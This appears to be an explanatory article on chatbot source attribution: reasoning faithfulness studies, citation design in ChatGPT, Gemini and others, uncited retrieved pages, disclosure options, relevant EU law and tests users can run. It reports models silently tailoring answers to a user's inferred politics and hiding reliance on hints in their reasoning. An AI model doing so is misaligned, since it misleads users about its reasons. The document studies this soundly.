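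A more recent test is closer to how search chatbots work, because the hint can arrive in retrieved material. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers supplied a cue about the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The cue arrived in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

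Gema and colleagues then checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. This is a stricter standard than merely mentioning the cue. They measured silent tailoring as:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and the decision appears in the reasoning in 60 percent of those cases, the rate of silent tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. All 15 models tailored silently more often when the cue came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points, even though the wording was identical. All 15 were also less likely to state the decision when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

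Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between how open they were about tool results and about user messages in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek models improved by becoming more open about tool results.

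The exact rates depend on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was used to classify what counted as stating a decision. GPT-5.6 Luna, using the same rules, counted more such statements for every model, but the main pattern held. The cues also concerned the user's preferences, so the results may not apply to evidence about coffee. A model might readily report that it relied on a medical review, but less readily report that it was telling the user what they wanted to hear. The study didn't include closed commercial models.

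### Training models to explain themselves

Training may partly explain why models don't mention hints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model practised arithmetic with hints that were correct 75 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the answer, so copying the hint is an easy way to earn a reward. The model increasingly followed wrong hints, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method all substantially increased how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. The result is promising, but arithmetic with a planted hint is much simpler than combining several articles.

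Developers can also train models directly to report on themselves. Plunkett and colleagues found that practice in reporting improved GPT-4o's accounts of its preferences. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that training a single added vector raised the detection of new injected concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models to report on their internal states. Lederman and Mahowald cite this work as evidence that such reporting can be learned.

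Training rewards a report for being accurate, whatever the report is based on. A model trained to explain its answers about health could therefore score well by learning that large studies usually matter most, without consulting any trace of how it produced the answer. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports about an internal signal can rely on other information that happens to correlate with it. Training on cases where researchers had altered the signal reduced this problem. The equivalent for reports about sources would be to train on conversations in which researchers had measured or changed each document's influence.

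Atkinson and colleagues looked inside their Qwen3 models for signs that accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences, but only one reported them accurately. The researchers scored how much each newly trained component contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences, and compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

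In the accurate models, the components that mattered most for choosing and for reporting were in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, those for reporting were also in layer 38, but those for choosing were in layer 49. The inaccurate models may store their preferences too late in the network to put them into words. In line with this, Qwen3-14B gave much more accurate reports when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

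If this held for ordinary chatbots, a developer could check whether a self-report is likely to be grounded without already knowing the right answer. But the accurate models in the comparison all came from a later checkpoint of the same training run than the inaccurate ones, so the difference in similarity might partly reflect the longer training. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the researchers tried it only on fixed preferences, not on the influence of documents.

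## What can users be shown, and what can they test themselves?

A chatbot's account of its own answer may be wrong, so users need other evidence of where the answer came from. Most products offer citations, but these show less than they seem to.

### What the products show

When ChatGPT searches the web, its answer may contain citations that the user can open or, on a desktop computer, preview by hovering over them. According to OpenAI's help page, the Sources panel lists the cited sources along with "other relevant links", so a page in the panel may have no connection to any sentence in the answer. The help page doesn't describe a way to see the queries ChatGPT sent.

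Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes links to websites, uploaded files or emails that may be "related to parts of" an answer, and notes that some answers have no links. In 2024, Google said more explicitly that links from an older feature, which searched the web for text similar to Gemini's statements, did not necessarily lead to pages Gemini had used to write its response. Asking Gemini doesn't solve this, since Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

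*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine assistants in July 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All nine placed references in the text, and six also listed them in a sidebar. The number of references seemed to depend partly on the product's design. Claude gave exactly ten every time, which Ouyang and Narechania suspect was a fixed setting, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. A long list is therefore weak evidence that an answer is based on a lot of research.

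These designs change often. *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported in August that ChatGPT's Sources button had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu. Developers can see more than ordinary users. Anthropic, for example, lets them receive search results as separate blocks alongside Claude's answer.

### What a citation tells the reader

A user can check whether a citation is correct by opening the page and looking for the claim. Reading the page can't show whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the page also affected the answer. Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages that support it, so those pages can't have affected the answer. Such citations can still help a reader verify a claim, but Wallat and colleagues call them unfaithful by design.

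Citations can also support the wrong part of an answer, so counting them can mislead a reader about how well the answer is supported. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cited three documents for the book's title, which the user had already supplied, and none for the claim that the coma lasted three months.

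Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, asked trained annotators to judge where each statement in 1,200 answers came from. The answers were written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models, each with ten retrieved passages in its context. The annotators attributed 87.0 percent of statements to the passages, 9.3 percent to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1 percent to the model's training and 0.6 percent to the user's question. They judged only from the text, so a fact in a passage that the model had also learned in training would count towards the 87.0 percent, and the true influence of training could be much larger than 3.1 percent.

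The annotators then corrected the citations. Of their decisions, 67.8 percent kept a citation, 6.9 percent deleted a misleading one, and 6.7 percent added a more credible source that had been retrieved but not cited. A user would rarely notice that a better source was missing. Xu and colleagues point out that Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot show only the retrieved sources that they cite.

### Pages retrieved but not cited

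In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many pages go uncited by subtracting the number of pages each answer cited from the number in the model's search log. They used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, taken from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers came from 11 search models, which LMArena had reached through the developers' interfaces.

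| Models | Pages in the log (median) | Pages cited (median) | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

These medians come from different mixes of questions, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model to estimate the gap for a typical question about current affairs with five search results:

expected gap = probability of any gap × average gap when there is one

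For Gemini, the probability was 70.3 percent and the average gap about 4.3 pages, which gives 3.04 uncited pages per question. The figure was 3.12 for Sonar and 0.18 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's low figure may reflect an incomplete log rather than more thorough citation. About 7 percent of its citations pointed to pages missing from its log, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the log to roughly the pages that GPT-4o cited.

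Strauss and colleagues describe the gap as exploitation of websites. They assume, but didn't test, that a model used every page in its log. A page can be in the context without affecting the answer, in which case leaving it uncited is accurate. Conversely, listing a source doesn't establish that the answer made real use of it. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) therefore separates nominal citations from deep ones.

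The missing pages would still matter to someone studying emphasis. If a chatbot opened with the risk to heavy coffee drinkers, a full list of pages could show whether its search failed to find the large cohort study or the model was given the study and left it out.

Products in 2026 cite sources far more often than these figures suggest. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked the web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Only 8.8 percent of the 2,848 answers had no citation, and Gemini averaged 7.3 sources per answer. The products may have improved, but the questions were also different, and a company's web version can behave differently from the interface it offers developers.

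### What kind of pages get cited

Allaham and Diakopoulos used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to estimate how many of the cited pages were written by AI. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram flagged 3,056 of these, or about 16 percent. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. These percentages don't exactly match the study's own totals, so small differences between products mean little.

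The result depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models. It failed to flag 31 percent of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text, though people may have written some of those articles. If Pangram also missed 31 percent of the AI-written pages among those cited, and never flagged a page written by a person, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23 percent (16/0.69) rather than 16 percent.

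An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and some of the flagged pages were on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The more practical problem is that readers can't tell when a page is AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages, and none disclosed the use of AI. Most of the flagged pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited websites supplied 23.8 percent of all citations but only 2.9 percent of the flagged pages, so a page from a website the reader recognises is probably less likely to be AI-written.

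A page can also have a financial tie to whatever it recommends. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a way to record this. An auditor asks whether the source has a relevant tie (I), whether the answer adopts the source's claim (A), whether the tie matters for interpreting that claim (M), and whether the answer discloses it (D). Each reply is 1 for yes or 0 for no:

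omission = I × A × M × (1 − D)

Suppose a chatbot recommends a coffee machine based on a review whose author earns a commission on sales. If the answer doesn't mention the commission, the result is 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, even if the review supports everything in the answer. If the answer does mention it, the result is 0. If the auditor can't determine one of the four values, the case stays unresolved, because failing to find a tie doesn't prove that the source is independent.

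That rule makes the method cautious. Each question can be answered yes, no or unknown, which gives 81 combinations. The rule classifies one as an omission and 15 as not omissions, and leaves 65 unresolved. Zhou and colleagues have checked only that their software applies the rule correctly to invented records, so their work doesn't show how often chatbots omit such ties.

### Do users check?

Ouyang and Narechania also asked 12 students to use the nine assistants and judge the accuracy of their answers. The students pointed at or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time with every assistant. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for pointing and 12 percent for clicking. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including with assistants whose references were less accurate. The students may have read the references without moving the mouse, or already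 known some of the answers.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot features in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to the participants, even though they felt no need to check the citations. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used, which can confirm that Copilot quoted a page correctly but can't show what its search missed.

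Better-designed citations may help people catch mistakes. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments with a data-analysis chatbot whose citations linked each claim to the steps and results of the analysis behind it. When the chatbot made no errors, people rated its claims as more accurate if they had citations. When it made occasional errors, people seemed to rate the incorrect claims as less accurate if they had citations than if they had program code or no explanation. These citations contained what a reader needed to refute the claim, whereas checking a claim against a long medical review takes much more work.

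Both small studies involved older products or few people, so their percentages won't apply to every user. But both found that adding a link does not get most people to follow it, and any further disclosure would have the same problem.

### What else could be disclosed

Providers could show more than citations. The table lists five kinds of disclosure, some of which already exist.

| Disclosure | Who could provide it, and at what cost | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
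|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores for retrieved sources | The provider, or anyone running an open model. For 15 sources, a leave-one-out test takes 16 runs of the model | Which sources changed the probability of a claim | Near-copies hide each other's influence, and readers may take a high score for a sign of quality |
| Passages retrieved but left out | The provider, which has them already. The main costs are permission to show the text and space on the screen | What the model had available but did not cite | Being retrieved doesn't mean being used, and the provider may shorten the list |
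| Links to matching training text | A developer with its full training data and an index of it. Ai2 does this for its Olmo models in a few seconds per answer | Where the same wording appears in the training data | Matching text may have had no effect on the answer |
| System prompts | The provider, at almost no cost. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's | Instructions about balance, caveats and sources | The published text may be incomplete or out of date, and the model may not follow it |
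| Summaries of training data | The developer, which has to compile records of its data | The main kinds of source, and sometimes the main websites | A source's share of the raw data may differ greatly from its effect on an answer |

The list of retrieved pages, in the second row, offers the best value because it costs the provider little and readers can understand it without knowing anything about probabilities. Influence scores would give more information about causes, and a provider could limit the expense by calculating them only when a user asks about a particular sentence. The provider should also run the model once with no sources, to show when it can produce the claim without them.

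Strauss and colleagues propose a standard record of each search to make such lists comparable. Each retrieved page would carry an identifier and the search software's relevance score. An auditor could then list every page the model received, check which ones it cited, and look for highly ranked pages that it did not cite. The record would not show how the model used the pages.

### What the law requires

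The EU's AI Act covers the last row of the table. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, both open and commercial, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Under the European Commission's template for these summaries, providers name large public datasets and give general descriptions of licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For text they collected from the web, they list the top 10 percent of website domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. A reader could learn that a particular health website was among a model's larger sources. But providers don't have to list individual pages or say how often they repeated a source in training, so the summary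 couldn't show whether the text the model learned from mentioned the benefits of coffee more often than the risks.

Since January 2026, California has required a "high-level summary" of training datasets that includes their sources or owners. But OpenAI's statement under that law lists only broad categories.

Another EU law, Regulation 2019/1150 on fairness for businesses that depend on online platforms, requires search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those factors (Article 5). It defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites in response to a query on any subject and returns results "in any format". A chatbot that searches the web could fit this definition, but one that answers from training alone doesn't search any websites. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation,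 so this duty may not last.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use to choose or rank what users see. But the Act defines an online platform as a service, such as a social network, that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public. A chatbot that answers users privately doesn't fit this definition well.

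Even if these rules apply to chatbots, they concern the order in which a service ranks information. A provider might have to say that its search favours recent pages, for example, but it wouldn't have to explain why a model that read ten pages opened its answer with a finding from the seventh.

### Tests that users can run

A user can learn something about how a chatbot weights information by changing one thing at a time and comparing the answers. The user first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing changes. For example, in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with copied words, the words they planted appeared in many of the new answers, but the same words also came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers when they had planted nothing, because the model had produced those words in the first place.

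**Repeating the question** can show whether an emphasis is stable. The user can ask the same question in several new conversations, with any memory feature turned off, and note which claim comes first. The conversations need to be new because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. If the coffee answer opens with the benefit nine times out of ten, that emphasis is stable, but if it does so five times out of ten, a single answer shows very little. Search features add to the variation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues, who found a 33 percent inconsistency rate in whether Google's AI Overviews appeared at all when they repeated a query.

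Small samples can mislead. Suppose the benefit comes first in 7 of 10 answers before a change and in 3 of 10 afterwards. If the change had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 18 percent of the time. With 14 of 20 answers before and 6 of 20 afterwards, the figure is about 3 percent. Twenty conversations for each version are therefore enough to detect a large effect, but users cannot detect subtle effects without access to token probabilities.

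Users can sometimes turn search off and ask the same question again. If the chatbot still makes the claim, it can produce the claim from training, and the page it cited earlier may have made little difference. The page could still have contributed, because the model could have used either source. If the claim disappears, the search results probably supplied it. Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* describes a switch for some users, but says the new version of Claude has none and searches when this helps. Users without a switch can ask the chatbot not to search, but that instruction might change the answer in other ways.

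**Removing or reordering sources.** A user can paste in several articles, tell the chatbot to answer from them, and then repeat the question with one article left out. This leave-one-out test counts answers instead of measuring probabilities. Articles that repeat each other should be removed together. Reversing the order shows whether position matters, as it did for some models in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

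The user can also change a detail in one article, such as "two or three cups" to "four or five". If the answer repeats the new figure, the model must have taken it from that article. However, this doesn't show that the model relied on the article before the change.

Users can ask the same question in another language, which can reveal a difference in emphasis like the one Waight and colleagues found for political questions. With search on, the language also affects which pages the chatbot finds, so the test works best with search off or with the same pasted sources. Even then, it can't separate the effect of the training text from that of post-training. The translation also needs care, because a word with a slightly more negative meaning could cause the difference.

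All these tests apply only to the version of the product the user tried. The provider can change the model, the system prompt or the search software at any time, and the user may not know that it has.

### Objections to showing more

Publishers might use detailed disclosures to manipulate answers. They already have reasons to try, and Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a report about brands that publish AI-written "best of" lists with themselves in first place. If chatbots displayed exact influence scores, a coffee seller could keep rewriting a page until its score rose. Khan and Bhuyan needed only four copied words to move some citations to an irrelevant passage. Secrecy slows this trial and error but doesn't prevent it, because a seller can already ask the same question hundreds of times and count how often its page appears. The risk of manipulation is therefore a good reason to show influence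 in broad bands, such as high and low, but a weak reason to hide the list of retrieved pages, which gives sellers little information they couldn't find anyway.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. EU law on rankings allows for this, since Article 5 doesn't require search engines to reveal their algorithms, or information that would let people manipulate results in ways that harm consumers. Strauss and colleagues suggest identifying pages by a hash, a string of characters calculated from a page's address or content. Someone who has the page can calculate the same hash and confirm that the model retrieved it, without the provider publishing the text. This would suit publishers and auditors better than ordinary readers, who need names and links. Trade secrets are a more convincing reason to withhold complete training data, which is expensive to assemble and may contain licensed or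 private material. Ai2 publishes its data, but as a non-profit institute it has less to lose than OpenAI or Google.

False reassurance is harder to answer, because the user studies suggest that it already happens. If people trust an answer more when it has links they never open, they may trust it even more when each link has a score, and read "high influence" as "good evidence". A seller's blog post could then gain credibility because it had distorted the answer. The data-analysis experiments suggest that a disclosure is more useful when it shows readers the evidence for a claim directly. A chatbot could display the supporting sentence beside the claim, with a plain label such as "the answer changes without this page" and a separate note on who published the page and whether they sell coffee.
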